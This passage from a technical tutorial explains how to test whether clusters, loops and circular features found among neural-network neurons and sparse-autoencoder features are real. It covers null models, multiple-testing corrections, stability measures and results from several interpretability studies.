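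The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/40, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. It then keeps every cluster up to the last one that meets its limit. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.004, and the other 36 are above 0.05, Bonferroni keeps two clusters and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps four. Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, which is that on average at most 5% of the clusters it keeps are false. Researchers often report the p-value after this adjustment, called a q-value.

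Clusters in a merge tree are not independent, because small ones sit inside larger ones. The analyst can account for this by recording only the longest lifetime in each artificial table, then keeping a cluster in the real data if it outlasts that lifetime in at least 95% of the tables. This limits the chance of any false positive to about 5%, however much the clusters overlap, provided that the null model is right.

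The correction has to cover everything the researcher tried. If she examines 40 clusters in each of 12 layers, she has run 480 tests and should expect 24 false positives at the 5% level. If she also tries three distance formulas and reports the best result, she should expect more false positives.

### Loops among genes

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran a large search of this kind. OpenAI's AI system Codex 5.3 proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, and compared it with a similar network called Geneformer. The points are genes, not neurons, and each gene's position comes from the activations it produces in a layer, averaged over many cells.

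The loop test added up the persistence of all the loops among 350 genes and compared the total with those from 20 artificial versions of the data, made by shuffling each coordinate separately across the genes. For lung cells, the real total was significantly higher in 11 of the 12 layers. For immune cells and a second set of lung cells, it was higher in all 12.

This is the weakest kind of null model, as Kendiukhov acknowledges, so the result means only that the coordinates are related to one another in a way that produces loops. The strength of the evidence is also uncertain. Nine of the lung layers have reported p-values below 0.01, but ranking the real data against 20 artificial versions can't give a p-value below 1/21, or about 0.048. The smaller values must come from pooling several runs or from assuming a shape for the null distribution.

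A second null model gave the opposite result. It linked each gene to its nearest neighbours, usually 12 of them, and then rewired the links at random while keeping each gene's number of links the same. None of 24 tests was significant against these networks. Kendiukhov concludes that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours and are not a deeper property of the geometry.

If the test filled in triangles in the usual way, a simpler reason may be that the rewired networks had so many loops that real data could hardly have had more. If 350 genes have 12 links each, there are 2,100 links. A spanning tree uses 349 of them, and each of the other 1,751 closes an independent loop. Links between near neighbours form many triangles, which fill in most of these loops. Random links form only about 220 triangles, so more than 1,500 loops stay open.

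The search also included 19 methods for matching individual genes across the two networks. None ranked the correct partner first more than 1% of the time, yet the same paper reports 72% for canonical correlation analysis, which rotates and stretches two sets of points to align them. This is probably because canonical correlation analysis requires the genes to be paired before it can compute the fit, whereas many of the 19 methods had to infer the pairs from the geometry alone. The two networks arrange the genes similarly, but the arrangement is not distinctive enough to identify a gene by its position.

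About 27 of the 141 hypotheses passed the test against the first null model used for each, and fewer than 15 passed when Kendiukhov required a result to pass against every null model. If all 141 had been false, about seven would have passed a 5% test by chance. So some of those that passed are probably true, but the count doesn't show which, particularly since the AI system chose new hypotheses based on earlier results.

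### Loops among living neurons

A study of real neurons has the opposite problem, a null model with almost no loops. In *Emergent topological structure in spontaneous brain-organoid activity*, Bodnia, Basart and colleagues (2026) analysed 18 recordings from brain organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human or mouse brain tissue. Each recording lasted 3 to 30 minutes and covered 25 to 197 neurons. One neuron can appear as several in such recordings, so they first removed 361 likely duplicates from the 2,419 apparent neurons.

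They measured how strongly each pair of neurons fired together and added links from the strongest to the weakest. They plotted the number of loops against the share of links added and tested the area under that curve. This area depends only on the order of the links, so it doesn't require choosing between distance formulas.

The null model used swaps that kept the number of spikes from each neuron and the number of spikes in each millisecond. This matters because organoid neurons fire in bursts, and bursts alone make all the neurons look related. With 100 artificial recordings for each real one, 14 of the 18 real recordings had significantly more loops than the null model. For 13 of them, no artificial recording matched the real one, which gives p = 1/101 and q = 0.014 after the Benjamini-Hochberg adjustment for 18 tests. For the fourteenth, one artificial recording did, and q was 0.025.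 None would have passed a Bonferroni correction, because 100 simulations can't produce a p-value below 0.05/18.

Bodnia and colleagues acknowledge that a real recording needs very few loops to pass this test when its artificial versions rarely contain any. For all but one of the recordings of ten minutes or longer, at most five of the 100 artificial versions contained a loop. One recording with 44 neurons passed with an area of 0.0021. A three-minute recording with 122 neurons had an area of 0.374, nearly 180 times as large, but failed because its artificial versions also had many loops.

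The null model has so few loops because, once the swaps have removed any selective firing, the correlation between two neurons is close to the product of two numbers, one for each neuron. In such a network, the neuron with the highest number is linked to every other neuron that has any link. It therefore forms a triangle with every link between two other neurons, and these triangles fill in any loop. So the significant recordings contain something beyond bursts and firing rates, but it could be any selective pattern of firing that leaves a few loops open, and the p-value doesn't measure how much of it there is.

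Bodnia and colleagues also tested how much the loops depend on the neurons that form them. Deleting a random 10% of the neurons from the data left a median of 94% of the loop area, while deleting the same number of loop-forming neurons left 71%. The loop-forming neurons also had stronger links than average, which could have explained the difference, so they also deleted equally well-connected neurons from outside the loops. In 13 of 14 recordings, this changed the persistence diagram less than deleting the loop-forming neurons did. They deleted neurons only from the recorded data, not from the tissue, so the comparison concerns the correlations and not what the organoid does.

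## Whether the same cluster returns with new inputs, settings or training runs

A cluster can pass every test against a null model and still disappear when the inputs change, as the watermark neurons in the earlier example did. To check for this, the analyst clusters the neurons again under changed conditions and measures how much of the original group comes back.

### Scoring one cluster at a time

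Christian Hennig's method, from *Cluster-wise assessment of cluster stability* (2007), gives each cluster its own score. Applied to neurons, it has four steps:

1. Cluster the neurons using all the inputs.
2. Resample the inputs, as in the bootstrap described earlier, and cluster the neurons again.
3. For each original cluster, find the new cluster that overlaps with it most, and record the overlap.
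4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and average the overlaps for each original cluster.

The measure of overlap is the Jaccard index,

J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

which is the number of neurons in both clusters divided by the number in at least one of them.

In the seven-neuron example, suppose the original cluster is ABC and a resample gives ABCG and DEF. ABC and ABCG share three of four neurons, so their overlap is 0.75. ABC and DEF share none, so the best match is 0.75. If two more resamples give ABC exactly and another splits it into AB and C (a best match of 2/3), the average best match over the four resamples is 0.85.

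Each cluster needs its own stability score because, as Hennig points out, one clustering can contain both very stable and extremely unstable clusters. A new cluster whose overlap with the original is above 0.5 is the original's only counterpart, since it contains more than half of the original's neurons and no other new cluster can.

A high score means less for a very large cluster. If a resample lumped all 258 driving features together, the collapsed component of 238 features would still score 238/258, or 0.92.

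R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling* describes clusterboot, a program that carries out Hennig's method. It can also take subsets of the data, shift the points slightly or replace some of them with noise. An analyst who gives it a table of neurons should check what it resamples, because resampling neurons tests something different from resampling inputs.

Resampling also repeats any coincidence in the original inputs. In the earlier example of 100 unrelated neurons on 64 inputs, every resample comes from the same 64 inputs, so the closest pair keeps a correlation of about 0.45 on average and will often be the closest again. On 64 fresh inputs, the chance that the same pair is the closest is 1 in 4,950.

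### Scoring a whole partition

To compare two complete partitions of a layer, we can count pairs of neurons. Let N be the number of all pairs, T₁ and T₂ the numbers of pairs that share a cluster in the first and second partition, and B the number that share a cluster in both. Two random partitions with the same cluster sizes would have T₁T₂/N such pairs in common on average. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts this chance agreement:

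ARI = (B − T₁T₂/N) / (½(T₁ + T₂) − T₁T₂/N).

It equals 1 for identical partitions and averages 0 for random ones.

For example, the first partition might be ABC, DEF and G alone, and the second ABCG and DEF. Then N is 21, T₁ is 6, T₂ is 9 and B is 6, so the index is 0.70. The partitions agree on 18 of the 21 pairs, so the index without the correction for chance would be 0.86.

Mucha, in *Assessment of Stability in Partitional Clustering Using Resampling Techniques*, considers the adjusted Rand index and the averaged Jaccard index the most general measures for resampling. The two can differ greatly when a small cluster is unstable. Suppose a layer of 100 neurons has clusters of 60, 37 and 3, and a resample keeps the two large ones but splits the small one into single neurons. The adjusted Rand index is 0.999, while the small cluster's Jaccard index is only 0.33. The Jaccard index is therefore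 the better choice for testing a particular cluster.

### Checking the correlations on held-out inputs

Maksim Kazanskii, who developed *FlowGenesis*, used a simpler check. He recorded the activations of a trained network's neurons on 1,000 random test examples and split the examples in half. He clustered the neurons by average linkage on the first half, then kept those clusters fixed and recomputed all the correlations on the second half.

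In the network trained on clothing images, three groups of neurons remained strongly correlated on the second half. The groups in the network trained on colour photographs were smaller and looser. Kazanskii shows these results as coloured grids for one representative network per dataset and gives no score for agreement between the halves.

Unlike resampling, the check protects against coincidences, but strong correlations pass it very easily. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.80 on 500 examples, and their activations are normally distributed as assumed earlier, their correlation on another 500 will be between 0.75 and 0.84 about 95% of the time. Kazanskii didn't cluster the second half, so the grids don't show whether the procedure would have produced the same clusters. Clustering both halves separately and computing the Jaccard and adjusted Rand indices would test this with almost no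 extra computation.

Both halves came from the same test set, so a group like the watermark neurons would also pass.

### Changing the distance, the linkage and the number of inputs

The same scores can compare clusterings made with different settings. Comparing distance measures is informative only if they can produce different groups. Under single linkage, 1 − |ρ|, √(1 − |ρ|) and √(1 − ρ²) always produce the same groups, so finding a cluster under all three is no stronger evidence than finding it under one. Keeping the sign of the correlation, using ranks or replacing activations with attributions can all change the groups.

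The choice of linkage can matter more. The table shows what happens to ABC in the seven-neuron example. Neuron G is equally far from both groups under average and complete linkage, and the table gives the results if it joins ABC.

| Linkage | ABC complete at | ABC merges at | Best overlap with ABC at threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Complete | 0.18 | 0.40 | 1 |

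At a threshold of 0.30, single linkage has merged all seven neurons, so the overlap is 3/7. But ABC is a cluster at some threshold in all three trees. If the analyst looks for the best match anywhere in each tree, ABC scores 1 every time, even if it lasts for only a tiny range of thresholds. She should therefore either decide before the sweep how to choose a threshold or report the cluster's lifetime along with the overlap.

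Summaries such as "the cluster appeared in 90% of settings" can be misleading, because the settings are not a random sample. Adding more settings in which the cluster is bound to appear will raise the percentage.

More inputs make the correlations more accurate, so a cluster's overlap between independent samples should rise towards 1, as it also does for arbitrary clusters.

### How a wrong clustering can be stable

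Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), made this into a general objection to using stability to choose the number of clusters, k. Researchers often try several values of k and keep the one that gives the most stable result. They reason that too many clusters would split real groups at random and too few would merge them at random, so only the right number would give the same result each time.

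The objection concerns algorithms that choose the clustering with the lowest cost. K-means, for example, places k centres so that the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Ben-David and colleagues measure an algorithm's instability by

E d(A(S₁), A(S₂)).

The instability of a clustering algorithm A is the expected disagreement between the clusterings it produces from two independent samples, S₁ and S₂. The disagreement d is the chance that a random pair of points shares a cluster in one clustering but not in the other. Under this definition, A is stable if its instability falls to zero as the samples grow.

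The clustering algorithm is provably stable whenever a single clustering has the lowest cost. Large samples estimate the costs accurately, so the clusterings chosen from different samples are all close to the true optimum, and therefore to each other. The proof doesn't use the number of real groups.

For instance, points spread evenly between 0 and 1 form no clusters. Yet for every k, k-means has a single best solution, which cuts the interval into k equal pieces, so its clustering is stable.

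In another of their examples, the points form two clear clusters, spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With k set to 3, k-means has to split one of the intervals. If each interval contains half the points, splitting either one gives the same mean squared distance from the points to their cluster centers, so the result is unstable, as the usual reasoning predicts. But if the first interval contains 49% of the points and the second 51%, the mean squared distance is 0.823 when the second is split and 0.843 when the first is split. With a large enough sample, k-means then always splits the second interval, so three clusters are stable too.

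Ben-David and colleagues conjectured that k-means and similar algorithms are unstable whenever several clusterings tie for the lowest cost, but they could prove it only for certain kinds of symmetry. *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, by Ben-David, Pál and Simon, settled the main problem left open by showing that the number of optimal solutions determines whether k-means is stable.

The objection applies even more simply to neurons. The neurons are fixed and only the inputs vary, so the distances between neurons converge as more inputs are used. Any fixed clustering rule then gives the same clusters each time, unless some distances are tied. If we ask for five clusters in a layer with no real groups, we will get the same five from any large enough sample of inputs.

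### What stability is still good for

If a cluster changes between large samples, it depends on a near-tie, as ABCG does, and an analyst shouldn't rely on it.

Stability also depends on sample size. In the example with 49% and 51% of the points, about 45% of 100-point samples would give the wrong split, so three clusters would look unstable at that size. Samples of 100,000 points would almost never give the wrong split. A moderate sample can therefore show that a choice is nearly arbitrary when a very large one would not. It is hard to know which size to use. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) argue that no guarantee can bound the difference between stability in a finite sample and stability in the limit without strong assumptions about where the data come from.

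Lifetimes provide some of the missing information. When points cover the interval from 0 to 1 densely, single linkage joins them all within a narrow range of small thresholds, so none of the k equal pieces lasts as a cluster. In the example with two intervals, the two groups stay separate until the threshold reaches 8, the width of the gap, but the two halves of the second interval have almost no lifetime as separate clusters. An analyst who required both a long lifetime and stability would keep the two real groups and reject the stable division into three.

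Clustering programs also don't always find the clustering that minimises their objective. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010), a survey of this research, analyses idealised k-means separately from the algorithm people run, which can get stuck in a local optimum that depends on where it starts. The same is true of training a neural network or a sparse autoencoder, so a new seed can change the result even if the data stay the same.

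### Finding counterparts after retraining

Resampling the inputs doesn't change the network's neurons, but retraining does, so an analyst comparing clusters across training runs has to match neurons between the networks before computing a Jaccard index.

The usual approach is to compute the similarity between every neuron in one run and every neuron in the other, then choose the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this matching efficiently. Suppose features 1 and 2 in the first run have these cosine similarities to features P and Q in the second:

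| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Features 1 and 2 are both most similar to P. Matching feature 1 with P leaves feature 2 with Q, for a total similarity of 1.20. The Hungarian algorithm instead matches feature 1 with Q and feature 2 with P, for a total of 1.65.

This matching gives every feature a partner, even a poor one, so researchers also require a minimum similarity, usually a cosine of 0.7. In a layer with 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so hardly any random pair would pass. But two features that pass can still differ considerably, with directions up to 46 degrees apart.

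An analyst can compare the directions of two SAEs trained on the same network, because both dictionaries describe directions in the same layer. The layers of separately trained networks have no common directions, so the analyst can instead compare activation profiles on the same inputs.

*FlowGenesis* gives some evidence about retraining the network itself, whereas the SAE studies below retrain only the dictionary. Pairs of networks trained on clothing images from different random seeds gave the same prediction about 91% of the time. They scored about 0.9 out of 1 on centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. But after Hungarian matching paired their neurons, the paired neurons' weights had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.43. Neurons can respond alike with different weights, so this doesn't prove that their activations differed.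 It does show that two networks can arrange inputs similarly without having neurons with similar weights. Kazanskii doesn't report whether the neuron clusters returned in the other networks.

### How many SAE features return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed. Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched features between the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

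Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained from different seeds on Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained SAEs on Pythia-160M from nine seeds in all. About 35% of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. That description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test, but the feature's similarity to its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that a feature will return.

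Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each feature would return. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

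On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The paper classes 52% of the features as stable and 10% as unstable in one table, but 45% and 8% in another for what appears to be the same setup, so these figures are approximate. The rates also vary with the network and the dictionary size. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, 68% of the features in one layer were stable and 0.5% unstable. In Pythia-160M, doubling the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 features raised the unstable share in one layer from 10% to 47%.

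Gerasimov and colleagues let several features match the same partner, but switching to one-to-one Hungarian matching made little difference. The two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

As a null model, they also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the features these SAEs found were stable across seeds, yet an automated test gave many of the features' descriptions high scores. So the stability of features from the trained GPT-2 depends on something the model learned, not just on how SAEs are trained.

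### The training recipe changes the answer

The most common type of SAE in these studies, TopK, keeps only the k most active features for each token and sets the others to zero. (This k is unrelated to the k in k-means.) Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs for each of three values of k, with 8,192 features each, on one layer of Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs with the same k. The share of stable features was 64.2% at k = 64, 55.7% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

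Part of this collapse came from features that rarely fired. At k = 256, only 21.4% of the features fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens. Even among these more active features, only about 16% were stable.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, studied the same layer of the same network. With ordinary TopK training, fewer than 2% of features were shared across three seeds. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the share to about 35% of the features that survived. In a similar test on images of handwritten digits, the penalty raised the share from about 2% to 22.5%.

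But the penalty eliminated most of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features at k = 40. If about 35% of these were shared, that is roughly 600 features, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't test whether an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would do as well.

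Jedryszek and Crook used a stricter definition of a shared feature, but that can't explain the whole gap between 2% and 64% for the same layer, because fewer than 10% of their features had even a decoder match without the penalty. Their dictionary was also twice as large, and larger dictionaries usually have less in common. Training length may be another reason. Among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify, only 15% were stable after 50 million training tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. The 2% and 64% figures therefore depend on how the dictionaries were trained and compared, as well as on Pythia-70M.

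SAEs trained from different seeds may also match more closely in these experiments than they would in practice. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes features easier to match.

### Predicting which features will return

Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from a single run. They gave a simple classifier six measurements for each feature, such as how often it fired and how much worse the reconstruction was without it. At k = 64, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one 86.9% of the time. Firing frequency alone gave 0.610. Both scores exclude features that returned in only one of the other two dictionaries,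 and these features are presumably the hardest to classify.

The best single measurement, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Lim and colleagues found that features in crowded regions were more stable. They had expected isolated features to return more often, because they thought every run would be forced to find them.

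In a crowded region, where many features in the second dictionary point in roughly the same direction, a feature from the first could pass the 0.7 test with the wrong one. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the features fired. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of a feature and its second-best match had a median of at most 0.03. This is good evidence that the matches are genuine, but showing that matched features have the same effect on the network's output would require an intervention.

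The classifier also works on other networks. When trained on Pythia-70M and applied to Pythia-160M, it scored about 0.85, almost as high as one trained on Pythia-160M itself. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the six measurements to suit GPT-2. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing.

### When a subspace returns but its features do not

A feature can go unmatched even when the second dictionary covers the same space. Suppose one SAE learns three features with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a feature in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

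Gerasimov and colleagues propose that this explains many unstable features. To test the idea, they trained SAEs from several seeds on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. These returned only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 returned almost every time. The plane itself was much more similar across seeds than random planes would be.

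The evidence from GPT-2 is more indirect. The effective rank of a set of features is roughly the number of dimensions over which their directions spread. For the unstable features, it was 59% to 65% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for equally large sets of stable features. The main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in the others.

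But 59% of 768 is still about 450 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 59% of the squared length of any set of directions on average, so some of the agreement between such large subspaces is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable features in one dictionary from their decoder directions. It did almost as well on another dictionary, with an F1 score of about 0.7, whereas calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2. So the unstable features occupy similar regions in different dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature comes from this kind of mixing.

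These results are more compatible with those of Lim and colleagues than they first appear. Lim and colleagues argue that a crowded feature's match is the same feature, not an arbitrary direction from a shared subspace. But they checked firing only for stable features, while Gerasimov and colleagues use shared subspaces to explain unstable ones.

### Comparing clusters between training runs

Low stability of individual features limits how high the Jaccard index can be. Suppose the same cluster appears in two runs, with ten features in each. If only four of the ten have a counterpart in the other run, as the 42% figure for Pythia-160M would suggest, the index is 4/(10 + 10 − 4), or 0.25. An analyst using a cutoff of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the cluster had disappeared, because too few of its features could be matched.

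She can avoid this by comparing the groups as wholes. If a group's directions span r dimensions in each run, the overlap between the two subspaces is

(1/r) Σ cos² θᵢ,

where θ₁ to θᵣ are the principal angles, found by pairing the closest directions in the two subspaces, then the next closest at right angles to those, and so on. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces, including the three-feature example, where the Jaccard index is 0. For random subspaces of ten dimensions in a layer of 768, it averages 10/768, or 0.013. She should also compute it for random groups of ten features from the same two dictionaries, because features in general may favour some directions.

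The same subspace can contain different clusters. For example, two groups of features might span the same ten dimensions but fire on entirely different inputs. If a researcher claims that the features fire together, she also has to test both groups on a common set of inputs and check that they fire on the same ones.

None of these retraining experiments used persistent homology. The four SAE studies compared individual features or subspaces, and Kazanskii's clusters came from average linkage. Of the studies' measurements, neighbour crowding comes closest to clustering because it resembles the core distance in HDBSCAN, but it describes the surroundings of one feature and doesn't identify a group. The spanning-tree comparisons by Songdechakraiwut and Wu used H0 on separately trained networks but discarded the identities of the neurons. These experiments therefore leave open whether clusters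 with long lifetimes return more often after retraining than clusters with short ones. An analyst could test this by computing the merge tree for one dictionary, recording each cluster's lifetime, and measuring how well its subspace and firing pattern reappear in dictionaries trained from other seeds.

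## Loops and other shapes inside a group of neurons or features

A list of a cluster's members doesn't show how they are arranged. Suppose twelve neurons in an image network prefer edges at different orientations, spaced 15 degrees apart from 0 to 165. Turning an edge by 180 degrees returns it to its original orientation, so the neuron that prefers 165 degrees is a neighbour of the one that prefers 0, and the twelve form a ring.

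If each neuron's activation is 1 + cos 2(θ − θᵢ), where θ is the edge's orientation and θᵢ is the neuron's preferred orientation, then two neurons have a correlation of cos 2(θᵢ − θⱼ) over edges of all orientations. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.87, so under the distance 1 − ρ all twelve neurons merge at 0.13. H0 then shows one cluster, even though neurons on opposite sides of the ring, which prefer perpendicular edges, have a correlation of −1. H1 also shows a loop, which lasts from 0.13 to 1.5. Under 1 − |ρ|, opposite neurons are at distance 0, and the loop ends at 0.50.

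A loop among neurons suggests that their preferred stimuli change gradually and return to the start. In a loop among inputs, each point is a layer's activation for one input. If the inputs are the names of the days of the week, a loop means that the layer places Monday near Tuesday, Tuesday near Wednesday, and so on back to Monday. Two neurons can produce this loop if one follows the cosine of the day's angle and the other its sine, but a loop among neurons needs more than two of them.

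### The circle in convolutional filters

An early search for loops in trained networks used weights instead of activations. Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson (2018), in *Exposition and Interpretation of the Topology of Neural Networks*, studied convolutional layers whose filters have a 3 × 3 grid of weights for each input channel. They subtracted the mean from each grid, rescaled the grid, and treated it as a point with nine coordinates. A filter in the first layer of a network for greyscale images has only one grid, but filters in later layers have many, so a loop among those grids isn't a loop among whole filters.

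They then kept only the grids in dense regions, meaning the fraction p with the smallest distance to their kth nearest neighbour (the core distance in HDBSCAN).

The clearest result came from 100 networks trained on handwritten digits, each with about 99% accuracy. Their first layers contained 6,400 grids, and setting k to 200 and p to 0.3 left 1,920. The barcode had one long H0 bar and one long H1 bar, consistent with a circle. The grids were edge detectors whose orientation changed gradually around the circle, covering every direction. Carlsson and three colleagues had found the same circle in 2008 among small patches of natural photographs.

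| Training images | Networks | Layer | Grids | k | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | first | 6,400 | 200 | 0.30 | one circle |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | second | 204,800 | 10 | 0.10 | one very weak circle |
| Grey photographs | 100 | first | 6,400 | 200 | 0.50 | five clusters, no clear circle |
| Grey photographs | 100 | second | 204,800 | 15 | 0.10 | one circle |
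| Colour photographs | 60 | first | 11,520 | 200 | 0.14 | one circle |
| Colour photographs | 60 | first | 11,520 | 100 | 0.35 | three circles |
| Colour photographs, no max-pooling | 82 | first | 11,808 | 200 | 0.32 | two circles |

The fifth and sixth rows describe the same kind of network, trained for the same time. The densest 14% of grids form one circle, while the densest 35% also include two more circles that each cross the first at two points, which makes five independent loops. The extra circles include detectors for lines as well as edges. Both results can be right, since the first describes the most common grids and the second a wider selection. But k also changed between them, and Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson report no systematic sweep of k or the density cutoff. An analyst who tries several cutoffs and reports the clearest circle has the multiple-testing problem described earlier.

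Pooling the grids of 100 networks could also produce a circle that no single network contains. There is some evidence against this. The 2,048 second-layer grids of one network trained on grey photographs formed a circle, as did those in 11 of the 12 layers examined in VGG16, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs. (This evidence comes from graphs that summarise the points, not from barcodes.)

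The shapes change during training. *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, a later post about this work, describes the first-layer grids of the grey-photograph networks as roughly random after 100 training batches. The circle was visible in the first layer after 400 batches but broke up at 500, and one began to appear in the second layer at 2,000.

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson also tested whether the circle was useful. They fixed a network's first layer to evenly spaced points on an ideal circle, trained the rest on handwritten digits, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Averaged over three runs, it got 28% right, compared with 12% for a network with a fixed random first layer and 11% for one trained normally. Guessing among ten digits would get about 10%, so the other two networks did little better than chance. The circle evidently helped, but the experiment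 didn't test whether a few good edge detectors would have helped as much.

### Circular features in language models

According to the same post, analysing a language model's weights or activations directly gives limited insight, and an analyst needs something like an SAE first. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs and found circles without persistent homology.

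"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" groups SAE features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, using two methods, one of which is single linkage with a fixed cutoff. It then reconstructs the activations from one cluster's features at a time and plots the result. In GPT-2, the days of the week form a circle in one cluster's plot, the months in another, and the years of the twentieth century in a third.

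Engels and colleagues searched automatically by scoring each cluster's plots in two ways. The first score is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations of the plot, which is high when the plot can't be split into two independent features. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, which is low when the plot isn't a mixture of simpler features. Among 1,000 clusters, the weekday, month and year clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. A different way of combining the scores moved months to 105th. Neither score measures whether a plot has a hole, so a filled triangle could also rank highly. Engels and colleagues identified the circles by eye.

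They also checked whether networks use the circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 31 and 29 of 49 questions such as which day is two days after Monday. In early layers, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions, so a network can have a circle without being able to do the arithmetic the circle seems suited for.

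### Why a curve appears as a cluster of features

A circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it. But an SAE that represented the circle with only two features would need both active for almost every point, and its training penalises active features. Engels and colleagues argue that the SAE will instead learn many features, each pointing towards a different part of the circle. Neighbouring features then have similar directions, so they link up into one cluster.

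Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on nothing but a circle. In each SAE, every feature fired on its own arc. If the features are evenly spaced, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0 with 4 features, 0.71 with 8 and 0.97 with 24. A cutoff of 0.8 would give one cluster of 24 features in the largest SAE and no cluster in the other two, although the data are the same.

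When the distance from the centre also varied, the SAEs did not divide the shape in this way, and adding features soon stopped helping. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, so the simple demonstration may not apply to them. Michaud and colleagues leave open how often real SAEs use many features to represent one curve.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and studied concepts such as weekdays, years, colours and temperature. They distinguish three outcomes. In "capture", a few features span the whole curve and are active all along it. In "shattering", each feature covers a separate piece. In "dilution", many features overlap and no small set accounts for the curve. The trained SAEs mostly showed dilution, since reconstructing a curve took many more features than the number of dimensions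 it occupies.

Some of the features for years fired for particular decades, while others fired on years with the same last digit. A feature of the second kind connects years such as 1923, 1933 and 1943, so the features don't form a simple chain along the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues then tested which similarity measures group features by concept, using three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and correlation between activations both failed to separate the three concepts. Two measures based on which features fire together worked better. One was the probability that a feature fires given that another does. The other came from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of features is linked, positively or negatively, after accounting for their firing rates and all the other features. A strong negative link also counts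 as evidence that two features belong together, because features on different parts of one curve rarely fire at the same time.

That is a problem for clustering by direction, but nine features are a small test. Bhalla and colleagues may have selected them as in their reconstruction test, where each new feature had to explain what the earlier ones had missed. If so, the three features for a concept would tend to point in different directions, making cosine similarity less likely to group them.

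Two SAEs that divide the same curve into features can cover the same subspace without having matching features, but only if each uses few features. If each has three evenly spaced features on the same circle, the best cosine similarity between the two sets can be as low as 0.5. With eight each, it can't fall below 0.92, so every feature has a match.

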